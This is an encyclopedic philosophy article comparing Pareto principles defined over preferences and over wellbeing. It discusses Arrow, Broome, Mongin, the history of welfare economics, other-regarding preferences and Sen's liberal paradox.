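# Pareto principles defined over preferences and over wellbeing

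## Two versions of the Pareto principle

Under a Pareto principle, if everyone in a group ranks one option above another, that option also ranks higher for the group as a whole. The principle is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist, and underlies two common terms in economics. A "Pareto improvement" is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a state is "Pareto efficient" when no such change is available. Economists use the principle to assess taxes, markets and public works, and philosophers use it as a premise in arguments about equality, rights and risk.

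The Pareto principle has two versions because "better off" can refer to what people want or to what is good for them. Preference-Pareto ranks x as socially better than y if everyone prefers x to y, while welfare-Pareto does so if x is better than y for everyone. "Wellbeing" and "welfare" both refer here to how well a person's life goes for that person. The two versions give the same ranking as long as people prefer whatever is better for themselves. The rankings can differ when people are mistaken, when hardship has lowered their hopes, when they care about other people's lives, or when somebody else has shaped what they want.

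Much of the principle's appeal comes from being stated in terms of benefit. Hockett (2008) notes in *Pareto versus Welfare* that refusing a new law seems wasteful if it would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But Hockett also observes that most people who apply the principle read "better off" as "individually preferred".

To apply either version of the principle, the evaluator (whoever ranks the options on society's behalf, such as a planner, a voter or a moral observer) need not measure anyone's gain or weigh it against another person's loss. But a single dissenter can leave two options unranked. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which lets each choose 1,001 toys, to y, which lets each choose 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and will die under x but recover under y. Almost everyone would readily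 choose y, but neither version of the principle supports that choice, because four children prefer x and gain slightly from it.

### Weak, strong and indifference forms

Each version has a weak and a strong form, which Mongin (2015) sets out for preferences in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Under the weak form, x is socially better than y if everyone strictly prefers x. The strong form has two parts. Under Pareto indifference, two options are equally good for society if everyone is indifferent between them. Under strict Pareto, x is socially better than y if at least one person prefers x and everyone else either prefers x or is indifferent. Replacing "prefers" with "is better for" gives the corresponding forms for wellbeing.

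For any person i, let x Pᵢ y mean that i prefers x to y, and x Iᵢ y that i is indifferent between them. Let x Bᵢ y mean that x is better for i than y, and x Eᵢ y that the two are equally good for i. Without a subscript, B and E stand for "socially better than" and "socially as good as".

| Form | For preferences | For wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x B y | If x Bᵢ y for every i, then x B y |
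| Pareto indifference | If x Iᵢ y for every i, then x E y | If x Eᵢ y for every i, then x E y |
| Strict Pareto | If x Pᵢ y or x Iᵢ y for every i, and x Pᵢ y for at least one i, then x B y | If x Bᵢ y or x Eᵢ y for every i, and x Bᵢ y for at least one i, then x B y |

Suppose nine residents of a street do not care which of two bus routes the council picks, and a tenth prefers the northern one. Strong preference-Pareto ranks the northern route higher, but weak preference-Pareto does not rank the routes.

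The best-known use of the weak form is in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a founding result of social choice theory. This field studies rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. As Pearce states the theorem, for a finite group and at least three options, no rule can simultaneously accept every possible set of individual rankings, satisfy weak Pareto, rank each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Arrow's condition is a version of preference-Pareto because its premise refers only to what individuals strictly prefer.

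The two kinds of relation also differ in structure. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, gives each person one relation for preferences and another for objective interests. He assumes from the start that preferences rank every pair of options, but he does not assume this of interests. A life as a violinist might be neither better nor worse for someone than a life as a surgeon, but not exactly as good either. If a change moved one person from the first life to the second and benefited everyone else, nobody would be worse off, yet strong welfare-Pareto would not apply, because it requires the new state to be at least as good for each person.

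### Preference, choice, vote and taste

In these definitions, a preference is an attitude distinct from choice. It is a person's ranking of two options, all things considered. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) borrow Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well but can do nothing to become well. Some economists use "preference" as a technical term for a disposition to choose, and in that sense the sick person has no preference for being well.

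It is therefore necessary to specify what a unanimous group has agreed on, and Mongin separates four readings of the Pareto principle. The political reading treats the principle as an expression of democratic sovereignty, so whatever citizens unanimously decide should be done. Arrow left room for this reading in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), when he described voting as a method of deriving social choices from individual preferences. But people do not always vote for what they prefer. In Mongin's example, every elector votes for candidate X. Some like X best, while others prefer W or Z and vote for X for strategic reasons, and a few may even think X the worst of the three. The vote gives X a democratic claim to the office, but preference-Pareto does not support that claim, because the electors do not unanimously prefer X to W or to Z.

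Preferences can also be tastes, such as a liking for wine over beer. The economists' doctrine of consumer sovereignty draws on this reading, and Mongin finds little moral force in it. If someone prefers reading a book to doing gymnastics, it does not follow that he should skip the gymnastics, much less that libraries deserve more public money. A taste does not gain authority because everybody shares it.

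Mongin suggests that the defenders of consumer sovereignty had in mind that satisfying a person's tastes contributes to that person's welfare, as one consideration among several. Because welfare does have moral force, he formulates a principle of "compatible welfare", which says that when x brings more welfare than y to every member of society, the observer should take x. This is the same principle as welfare-Pareto. Mongin thinks it deserves serious consideration, though critics of welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's wellbeing or utility, could dispute it.

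The remaining reading is preference proper, on which the principle concerns only considered rankings. Suppose everyone in a society prefers that a certain bridge be built. The bridge will redirect trade in ways they may never have thought about, and their shared preference may reflect only taste. Mongin concludes that an observer needs to know people's reasons as well as their rankings, and he gives no authority to "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons. He still hopes to save some principle about preferences, whereas Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, dismisses the usual one as "an ill-begotten hybrid" of preference and goodness.

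### What makes a life go well

Whether preference and wellbeing can differ depends on what wellbeing is. Greaves and Lederman sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in pleasurable experience. Attitude-satisfaction theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. The most developed theory of this kind is the preference-satisfaction theory, according to which a life goes better the more fully it satisfies the person's preferences. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps including understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships and freedom, are good for people whether or not they desire or enjoy them.

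Suppose a smoker prefers to go on smoking. A hedonist would ask whether the pleasure of the cigarettes outweighs the misery of a later illness. An objective-list theorist might count the years of friendship and work the smoker is likely to lose. On the simplest preference theory, one state is better for a person than another if and only if that person actually prefers it, all things considered, so the smoker's preference alone makes smoking better for them.

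Two of the standard objections to this simple theory bear on the Pareto principle. First, satisfying some preferences, such as a wish to give to charity, does not seem to add to a person's own wellbeing. Second, some preferences rest on errors. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and wrongly believes that he must leave home at six to do so. He therefore prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past, although he would still catch the train if he left later and he likes being at home. It would be odd to conclude that leaving at six is better for him.

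Defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory respond by counting only self-regarding preferences, and only those the person would have if rational and fully informed. On this revised theory, wellbeing no longer consists in the satisfaction of the preferences people actually have, so even a preference-satisfaction theorist can accept welfare-Pareto and reject preference-Pareto.

### When the two versions coincide

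The two versions are certain to agree when, for every person i and every pair of options x and y, i prefers x to y (x Pᵢ y) if and only if x is better for i than y (x Bᵢ y). The "if" half rules out cases where an option is better for someone who doesn't prefer it, and the "only if" half rules out cases where someone prefers an option that is no better for them.

If each person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for her, the weak forms of the two principles have the same consequences, because "everyone prefers x" and "x is better for everyone" are true of the same pairs of options. The strong forms also require indifference to match equal goodness. This follows if preference and betterness both rank every pair, because when a person prefers neither option, neither is better for her, so the two are equally good for her. If betterness doesn't rank some pairs, perhaps including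 the violinist's life and the surgeon's, a person might be indifferent between two lives that are not equally good for her.

The condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary, as an example that Green constructs for another purpose shows. Four people face options that are points on a line. Two of them prefer higher points although lower ones are better for them, and the other two prefer lower points although higher ones are better for them. On any pair of points, the group splits two against two in both preference and interest, so neither version of the principle ranks the pair and the two versions agree. They cannot agree in this way in a group of one, so the full condition is necessary if the weak forms are to coincide in every group, however small.

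The two principles can disagree even if preferences are good evidence of wellbeing. Suppose that 95 per cent of the people who prefer some option are right that it is better for them. In a town of 1,000 people who all prefer it, about 50 would gain nothing or be worse off. Preference-Pareto would rank the option higher, but welfare-Pareto would probably not apply, because it requires that no one be worse off. An approximate link between preference and wellbeing may be adequate for estimating averages, but a single person's loss can make a unanimity test fail.

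### How economists came to equate preference with welfare

Pareto distinguished the two ideas. From his *Cours d'économie politique* of 1896–97 onwards, he used the coined word "ophelimity" for a thing's capacity to satisfy a need or desire, and "utility" for its capacity to benefit a person objectively, for instance in health or intellectual development (Mornati 2013, *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*). His economic optimum concerned only ophelimity.

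The unanimity test grew out of Pareto's attempt, in an 1894 article, to prove that free competition yields the greatest total ophelimity. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's ophelimities are not the same kind of quantity and so cannot be added. Pareto revised the proof by expressing each person's gain or loss from a change in production as an amount of a single good. If all these amounts are positive, he reasoned, the ophelimity of society certainly increases. If some are positive and others negative, some people benefit at the expense of others, and there is no common unit in the theory for comparing their ophelimities.

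Many economists took up the same worry in the 1930s and 1940s. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, describe the change from an "old" welfare economics, which compared and added different people's utilities, to a "new" one that required only each person's ordering of the options. Pearce attributes this change to logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. An observer can learn a person's preference ordering by offering choices, but has no comparable test for how an option feels to the person who gets it. In 1950 Arrow assumed that, for the purposes of welfare economics, a person's preference ordering describes his tastes completely. An economist who accepts that assumption has no separate information about wellbeing to check the ordering against.

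Paul Samuelson was more guarded than many who followed him. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), he listed among the possible assumptions of welfare economics that individual preferences are to "count". He traced the idea to the individualist philosophy of the modern West, called it a "more extreme" assumption, and remarked that law and custom seldom follow it fully. Even sane adults may not eat and drink whatever they think best, and nobody may sell himself into bondage to consume more now. Economists, he added, had tended to treat such cases as exceptions. Mongin quotes the passage at length and concludes from it that the Pareto principle of economics concerns preferences and that the principle has no defence within economics.

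Ten years later J. de V. Graaff made the coincidence condition true by stipulation. "A person's welfare map", he wrote, "is defined to be identical with his preference map", where a map is a complete ranking of the options. Mongin calls this an extraordinary pronouncement, and it is hard to see what it could achieve. A definition can fix how economists use the word "welfare", but it cannot make smoking good for smokers. Under Graaff's definition welfare-Pareto restates preference-Pareto, so anyone who found welfare-Pareto compelling because of what "welfare" ordinarily means no longer has that reason to accept it.

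Economists could easily take this step without noticing, because "utility" has two meanings in economics, as Broome points out in *Lessons from economics*. In the theory of behaviour, it is a number that represents preferences, so one thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if the person prefers it. In welfare economics, it represents how well off a person is, and a "social welfare function" W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ) ranks states of affairs by the utilities of n people. Broome writes that economists tend to assume that a person's preferences always match what is better for her. He suggests they may believe either that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences or that people form their preferences by considering what is better for them. The first belief is a theory of value, while the second is a psychological claim that evidence could refute.

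Economists today are more alert to the difference than Graaff was, but they still often claim, for instance, that opening a new market will increase overall welfare under a wide range of circumstances. Mongin would replace this with the more modest claim that everyone would prefer the economy with the new market if they could compare it with the economy without it. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* (Baujard 2022) describes a practical version of the problem, which applied economists face when they use preferences as a proxy for wellbeing. If the proxy and wellbeing move in different directions, a government may adopt a policy that raises measured welfare while people's lives get worse. In a working paper of February 2025, Manski wrote that welfare economists still commonly assume that people's preferences are self-centred. Some philosophers and economists also continue to defend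 the theory behind using preferences as a proxy. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) argues that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare and isn't just evidence of it.

### How the two versions come apart

If preference and wellbeing can differ for one person, they can differ for everyone at once. The table below gives three ways this can happen.

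| Pattern | Example | Preference-Pareto | Welfare-Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers what is worse for everyone | All the people of a town prefer to go on smoking, though stopping would be better for each of them | Smoking is better | Stopping is better |
| An option is better for everyone and nobody prefers it | Two water pipes cost the same and the water tastes the same, so all residents are indifferent; one pipe leaches lead, which nobody knows | Weak form: no ranking. Strong form: the pipes are equally good | The lead-free pipe is better |
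| Everyone prefers an option that is worse for some | All residents, including the rich who will pay for it, prefer a tax-funded clinic for the poor; the rich end up worse off | The clinic is better | No ranking |

The town of smokers extends an example from Mongin, who says he prefers to keep smoking even if stopping would be better for him on the whole, counting the frustration of his taste. The two versions contradict each other in this case, so anyone who wants to keep both must hold that such a town is impossible, as the simplest preference theory implies. The water pipes create a contradiction only for the strong forms. An evaluator who accepts only the weak forms can rank the lead-free pipe higher without breaking either rule.

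Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why preferences and wellbeing can diverge. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. The residents who support the clinic illustrate the first reason. Ignorance about lead belongs with the second, though it leaves people indifferent, whereas a false belief might lead them to prefer the wrong pipe. Mongin's smoker fits neither description well, because he is thinking of his own life and knows that stopping would be better for him.

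In the clinic example, unlike the other two, nobody need be making a mistake. The rich residents may know exactly what the tax will cost them and still want the clinic. Welfare-Pareto does not count for or against the clinic, because it applies only when nobody loses, and the rich do. An evaluator may still judge the clinic better because the poor gain more than the rich lose, but that requires comparing different people's gains and losses, which the Pareto principle was meant to avoid. Preference-Pareto would rank the clinic as better without any such comparison, because the residents all prefer it.

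## Why should unanimous preference count?

According to preference-Pareto, if everyone prefers the clinic, the clinic is better. This inference from people's preferences to a judgement of value has three possible grounds. The constitutive ground is that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well. The evidential ground is that preferences are a good guide to wellbeing, even if wellbeing consists in something else. The authority ground is that a decision affecting only the members of a group is theirs to make, so their agreement settles what may be done even if they have not chosen the best option.

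### Preferences as what wellbeing consists in

The constitutive ground begins with the simplest preference theory, on which an option is better for someone exactly when she prefers it. Broome calls this view "preferencism" in *Modern utilitarianism*. Preference-Pareto follows from preferencism and welfare-Pareto together. If everyone prefers x to y, preferencism implies that x is better for everyone, and welfare-Pareto then implies that x is socially better. Preferencism alone doesn't rank options for a group, so the argument relies on welfare-Pareto and adds a theory of wellbeing to it.

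Broome notes that few authors defend preferencism in this form and that most rely on informed preferences instead. But the first step of the derivation then requires everyone to have an informed preference for x, and a survey finding that everyone actually prefers x does not establish that.

The word "satisfaction" may make preferencism look more plausible than it is. Satisfying a preference means making the world the way the person wants it, and she may feel nothing as a result. In Broome's example, someone prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she is dead and feels no satisfaction. An evaluator who relies on the constitutive ground is therefore not claiming that anyone will feel content.

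A more direct objection to preferencism, from Sen and Williams (1982) in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, is that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Under a severely oppressive regime, a person may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would lead her to want it. If all the regime's subjects were like this, preferencism would imply that freedom was not better for any of them. A preferencist could reply that they would want freedom if they knew what it was like. This reply works better for inexperience than for fear, since a frightened person may already know what freedom is like.

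Some preferencists make the broader claim that preferences also determine what is good overall. That claim would connect preferences to social betterness without welfare-Pareto. Broome (2008), in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, asks what would then determine how preferences fix the good. Majority rule, unanimity and a rule that gives old people double weight all turn preferences into a ranking. People may have preferences among these rules, but turning those preferences into an answer requires a further rule, so at some level the choice of rule must rest on something other than preference. Broome thinks this does preferencism no great harm unless the addition makes goodness depend on something besides preferences. A unanimity rule doesn't do that, but the claim that unanimity makes an option better is still a moral claim that preferences alone cannot establish.

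Preferencism may also explain why economists kept preference-Pareto when they gave up comparing different people's wellbeing. Broome calls the principle the "natural end of preferencism" because it is what remains of utilitarianism for someone who relies only on preferences and finds no basis in them for such comparisons. He finds it weak and fairly useless as a moral theory, because preferences are rarely unanimous.

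### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, but they partly defend welfare economics. In cost-benefit analysis, economists infer people's preferences from what they are willing to pay and use the satisfaction of those preferences to measure welfare. Hausman and McPherson argue that this practice does not depend on any philosophical theory of wellbeing. It requires only that preferences be evidence of what is good for people, and they argue that preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

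Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, points out that policy-makers may want to avoid taking a position on what wellbeing is, but they then need some other way to link preferences to it. In his later work, Hausman treats preferences as evidence of wellbeing "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts".

The evidential ground supports only a presumption, whereas preference-Pareto has no exceptions. If everyone prefers x, and there is no sign that they are misinformed or thinking mainly of other people, an evaluator may assume that x is better for each of them. But suppose all the residents of a town prefer one of two water pipes because they think its water is cleaner, and a laboratory then finds lead in that water. Their preference was evidence about which pipe was better for them, but the laboratory's finding is much better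 evidence.

Even the presumption depends on preferences being reliable. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson's defence is incomplete because someone still has to show that preferences are reliable. This seems hard to do while remaining neutral about wellbeing. To find out how often people prefer what is better for them, an economist must identify what is better for them without relying on their preferences, which seems to require at least part of a theory of wellbeing.

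One solution is to study cases where almost every theory of wellbeing agrees. Lead poisoning causes pain and damages the mind, so both hedonists and objective-list theorists count it as bad. An economist could study how often people avoid such harms. The results might not carry over to a choice between a demanding career and a large family, where the theories disagree and an evaluator has less to go on besides people's preferences.

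Someone who buys bread every week soon discovers a bad choice, but someone who chooses a pension may not discover one for thirty years. This is indirect evidence that preferences about bread deserve more trust than preferences about pensions, though it doesn't show how reliable either kind is. Preference-Pareto gives both kinds the same force when they are unanimous.

### Authority and Broome's "hybrid"

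Suppose the members of a gardening club all want to replace their orchard with a car park. A visitor might think the orchard is better for all of them and still believe the club should go ahead, because the land is theirs. The visitor accepts what Broome calls the democratic principle, which links people's preferences with what should come about and does not imply that the car park is better.

Broome contrasts this with what he calls the principle of personal good, which links each person's good with the general good. In a reply to the economist Marc Fleurbaey, he states the principle for a fixed population, and in that form it is the same as strict welfare-Pareto.

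| Principle | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic principle | Individual preferences | What should come about |
| Principle of personal good | Individual good | General good |
| Preference-Pareto | Individual preferences | General good |

Broome calls preference-Pareto an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it combines the starting point of the democratic principle with the conclusion of the principle of personal good. He thinks it is false and that one of those two principles should replace it.

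A principle can start from one kind of thing and reach a conclusion about another if the link between them can be explained. Doctors, for example, infer illness from temperature and can explain why a fever is a sign of illness. Preference-Pareto needs a similar explanation, and the constitutive and evidential grounds are both attempts at one. The authority ground doesn't provide one, because its conclusion is about what should happen. Broome's charge is therefore most damaging to people who defend preference-Pareto by appealing to democracy.

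A preferencist would lose nothing by accepting Broome's replacement, the principle of personal good, because it yields preference-Pareto if preferencism is true, by the derivation given earlier. Someone who had accepted only the principle of personal good would also not have to retract it if preferencism turned out to be false. In the preface to *Weighing goods*, Broome explains that he writes about people's good because this approach is more general, covering both cases where preferences determine what is good for someone and cases where they do not.

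The democratic principle has its own difficulty, because authority seems to belong to decisions more than to preferences. Suppose everyone on a street would prefer an old tree gone, but nobody has mentioned it. A contractor who correctly guesses this does not have permission to cut the tree down, but he does if the residents meet and agree to remove it. Their preferences were the same before the meeting, so his permission must come from the agreement. The authority ground therefore supports a rule about what people jointly decide, and Mongin uses the example of candidate X to show that people can decide unanimously without preferring the same thing.

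The different grounds favour the same option in most ordinary cases, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Green compares the Pareto principle with John Stuart Mill's liberal principle, under which society may not interfere with conduct that harms nobody else. He proves that, if preferences and welfare are related in a certain way, the liberal principle permits exactly the changes that count as Pareto improvements. He expects the two principles to lead to different conclusions where that relationship is implausible.

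### Adding people's reasons

Mongin disagrees with Broome that a political principle and a principle about welfare are the only two worth having. A unanimity principle about preferences might survive as well, but any defensible version, he argues, must satisfy three claims:

1. The evaluator needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. People's preferences between the options are not in themselves such a reason.
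3. The evaluator may take her reasons only from people's preferences and from the reasons they have for them.

The last claim makes the principle individualistic. The evaluator adds no values of her own, so Mongin calls her "non-creative". He suggests that under the usual form of the Pareto principle, she must still have reasons, but preferences are sufficient reasons and she may not consider anything else.

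Together, the three claims imply that the evaluator's reasons must come from people's own reasons. Suppose everyone wants a bridge because it will shorten the journey to the hospital. The evaluator can adopt that reason and conclude that the bridge is better. If people want it for conflicting reasons, she cannot adopt them all, and in Mongin's view their agreement does not commit her to any conclusion about whether the bridge is better.

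Mongin presents the use of reasons as necessary for a defensible principle but does not claim that it is sufficient. He considers only ideally reflective people who can defend their preferences, since it would be "too easy", he writes, to reject the Pareto principle by pointing out that people are sometimes irrational. Real people may share a bad reason. The residents who prefer the lead pipe all do so because they think its water is cleaner. An evaluator who uses only their reasons will endorse the pipe, whereas using the laboratory's finding means drawing on something none of them had considered.

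Someone sympathetic to Mongin could answer that the residents' underlying reason is that they want clean water. The evaluator would respect that reason by choosing the other pipe. This seems right, but the evaluator would then be ranking an option that nobody prefers above one that everybody prefers, which violates even the weak form of preference-Pareto.

### The inheritance argument

The water pipes illustrate a general objection, that preference-Pareto inherits the defects of the preferences it takes as inputs. The argument has three premises:

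1. Unanimous preference counts only because of what preferences stand for, such as people's wellbeing.
2. Some defects, such as false beliefs, cut the link between a preference and what it stands for.
3. Unanimity removes conflict between people, but it does not remove an error that they share.

When everyone's preference for x has such a defect, their unanimity is therefore no reason to rank x higher. This does not imply that x is worse, since people can be right by luck, and it does not apply to unanimous preferences free of these defects.

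Only the premise about shared error concerns unanimity in particular. Suppose ten neighbours all prefer a new heating system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right that it is better for her. If she is wrong, it is worse for her. If their errors are independent, the chance that the system is better for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the chance that it is worse for all ten is one in ten billion. Now suppose that they all rely on the same advertisement, which has a 90 per cent chance of being accurate for everyone and is otherwise wrong for everyone. The system then has a 90 per cent chance of being better for all ten and a 10 per cent chance of being worse for all ten. The chance that it is worse for everyone would still be 10 per cent if ten thousand people relied on the advertisement.

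Agreement can also come from a process that has nothing to do with whether people are right. Broome discusses an example in his chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). It concerns "extended preferences", which compare whole lives, such as a preference for being Antony, with his features and his life, over being Cleopatra. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues that social evolution will eventually lead everyone to the same extended preferences, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. In his model, people end up attributing more intense preferences to those with more bargaining power, so a utilitarian who relied on these comparisons would give the powerful the largest share of goods. Broome replies that such a history might explain people's beliefs about what is good for whom, but would not justify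 them.

People who rely on different grounds would resist the argument at different points. Someone who holds that wellbeing consists in satisfying actual preferences accepts that preferences count because of wellbeing, but denies that satisfying a defective preference can fail to make a person better off. This position is consistent, but it implies that the lead pipe is better for the residents as long as they prefer it. Someone who counts only informed preferences can't say this about preferences that rest on ignorance, so she must accept the argument in the residents' case. She could still reject it for defects that would remain after people had learned all the facts.

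A defender of the evidential ground already holds that preferences stand for something else, and she must allow that false beliefs can make them misleading. She could deny the premise about shared error by treating agreement as corroboration. Agreement is a good reason for confidence when people face similar questions and answer them separately, but the argument concerns errors with a common source. She can still deny that a particular group shares such an error. In the pipe case that denial would be false, and in many others it would need the evidence of reliability that Sarch asks for.

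On the authority ground, one can instead deny that unanimous preference counts only because of what preferences stand for. If the members of the gardening club have a right to decide about their orchard, their decision counts because it is theirs, even if it is a bad one. This response avoids the argument in its present form. But threats and lies can deprive an agreement of its authority, so a similar argument could start from defects that undermine consent.

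### Being better and being beyond override

Someone might therefore draw two conclusions from unanimity, that x is better than y and that nobody may override the choice of x. Neither implies the other. In the town of smokers, stopping may be better for every resident, but it may still be wrong for anyone to make them stop. Conversely, suppose everyone in a county chooses a bypass that would in fact be better for all of them, but the county council has no legal power to build it. A court may block the project without disputing its benefits.

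Sen and Williams separate utilitarianism's theory of how to assess states of affairs from its consequentialism, which is a theory of which actions to choose, given the states they bring about. A judgement that stopping is better belongs to the theory of assessment. It implies something about what anyone should do only when combined with consequentialism or some other theory of action, and even a consequentialist would count the harm that enforcing a ban might cause. Sen and Williams also point out that supposing one sovereign body decides what is right for a whole society is already a substantive political assumption. The evaluator in a Pareto principle may be a moral observer with no power over anyone.

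Judging what is good for someone is different from interfering with her choices. Broome expects many economists to suspect paternalism as soon as he separates a person's good from her preferences, and he answers that merely speaking of a person's good is not paternalistic. Someone can tell a friend that smoking is bad for her without taking away her cigarettes.

A defender of authority could still claim that it is good in itself for a society to do what all its members have decided, so carrying out their decision makes the outcome better. This claim is reasonable, but it makes respect for the decision one value among others, and a large enough loss of wellbeing, such as lead poisoning throughout a town, could outweigh it.

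## Preferences about other people's lives

Even fully informed people can prefer what is worse for them because they care how other people's lives go, as the clinic for the poor illustrates. In such cases, what people want for one another determines how sharply preference-Pareto and welfare-Pareto conflict.

### Spite, affection and sacrifice

Suppose a decision affects only two neighbours, Vera and Otto. Let (5, 5) stand for an outcome in which each has a wellbeing of 5, with Vera's number first. The numbers already include any pleasure or annoyance each gets from the other's situation. Vera and Otto loathe each other, and each ranks outcomes by their own wellbeing minus twice the other's.

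At (5, 5), each neighbour's score is 5 − 2 × 5 = −5. At (3, 3), it is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, so both prefer (3, 3). Preference-Pareto therefore ranks (3, 3) above (5, 5), although both neighbours are worse off at (3, 3). Welfare-Pareto gives the opposite ranking. Both neighbours would prefer (0, 0) to either, since each would have a score of 0.

Spite has to be strong to have this effect. If each neighbour subtracted only half of the other's wellbeing, (5, 5) would score 2.5 and (3, 3) would score 1.5, so both would prefer (5, 5). More generally, suppose Vera subtracts k times Otto's wellbeing and Otto subtracts m times Vera's. If a change lowers Vera's wellbeing by a and Otto's by b, Vera prefers the change when kb > a and Otto prefers it when ma > b. Multiplying the inequalities shows that both can hold only if km > 1. Vera's spite can therefore be mild (k = 0.5) if Otto's is strong (m = 3).

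Weaker spite can still prevent unanimity. When k and m are both 0.5, a move from (5, 5) to (6, 9) benefits both neighbours, but Vera's score falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Welfare-Pareto supports the move, but Preference-Pareto does not, because Vera would rather give up her own gain than see Otto gain more.

Suppose that Vera and Otto are devoted to each other, and each ranks outcomes by the sum of their wellbeing. They can have (4, 9), with a sum of 13, or (6, 5), with a sum of 11, where Vera's wellbeing is listed first. Both prefer (4, 9), so preference-Pareto ranks it higher. Welfare-Pareto does not rank the two outcomes, because Vera is worse off at (4, 9) and Otto is better off. As in the clinic example, an evaluator can accept both principles without contradiction.

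If everyone prefers more wellbeing for each person, other things being equal, they can never all prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. Let Vᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) be the score that person i gives to an outcome in which n people have wellbeing w₁ to wₙ, and suppose that each person's score rises whenever anyone's wellbeing rises. If everyone has more wellbeing in outcome y than in outcome x, everyone gives y the higher score, so they cannot all prefer x. Among such people, preference-Pareto implies every ranking that weak welfare-Pareto implies, along with others.

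This proof assumes that people care only about wellbeing, but many people also care about causes. Suppose Vera and Otto are the last inhabitants of an island, and restoring its medieval chapel would take much of their savings and health. Their wellbeing levels will be (3, 3) if they restore it and (5, 5) if they let it collapse. Each ranks outcomes by the sum of their wellbeing, plus 6 if the chapel survives. Restoring it scores 12 and letting it collapse scores 10, so both prefer to restore it, even though they are fond of each other and know it will leave them both worse off.

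Saving the chapel may make their lives go better, but the wellbeing figures already include that benefit. Anyone who thinks the case is impossible must hold that people who give things up for a cause they believe in never end up worse off, which would mean that nobody ever really sacrifices anything. The case of the spiteful neighbours makes preference-Pareto look mistaken, but the chapel case may count against welfare-Pareto, at least for someone who thinks old buildings are valuable in themselves.

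Economists have found similar effects in models of whole economies. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) give each person an "internal" utility, which roughly measures her wellbeing apart from comparison with others. Her full preferences can also depend on what other people consume. They construct an economy in which everyone always wants more for herself, yet no outcome that uses all available goods is Pareto efficient by people's full preferences. To exclude such cases, they assume that when total resources grow, there is some way of sharing them that everyone prefers. Vera and Otto at their most spiteful violate this assumption, because no increase in wellbeing could please them both.

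### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people can also bring preference-Pareto into conflict with personal liberty. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from matters that society should leave to the individual, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, even if most of the community objects. His example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a book, which Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, takes to be *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

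Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it. In a passage in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the philosopher G. A. Cohen explains that Lewd's desire to corrupt Prude is stronger than his desire for the book, while Prude thinks there is less danger in reading it himself than in letting Lewd read it.

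| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The paradox takes three steps:

1. Whether Lewd reads the book is his own business, and he would rather read it than have nobody read it. Lewd reading it is therefore better than nobody reading it.
2. Whether Prude reads the book is his own business, and he would rather nobody read it than read it himself. Nobody reading it is therefore better than Prude reading it.
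3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By weak preference-Pareto, Prude reading it is therefore better than Lewd reading it.

These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, another ranks higher. Sen proved that some sets of preferences will produce a cycle under any rule for ranking options that works for every possible set of individual preferences, lets each of at least two people settle the ranking of one pair, and satisfies weak preference-Pareto. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

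Whether welfare-Pareto leads to the same cycle depends on what wellbeing is. If each man's wellbeing depends only on whether he himself reads the book, both are better off when Lewd reads it than when Prude does. Welfare-Pareto then reverses the ranking in step 3, and the cycle disappears. But Sen thought both men might be happier if Prude read the book. In that case, a hedonist who accepts welfare-Pareto faces the same conflict with liberty.

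Dougherty and Edward (2022) show in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* that cycles cannot arise if each person's preferences about her own private matters are independent of everything else. Prude and Lewd violate this condition because each would give up his own wish about what he reads to change what the other reads.

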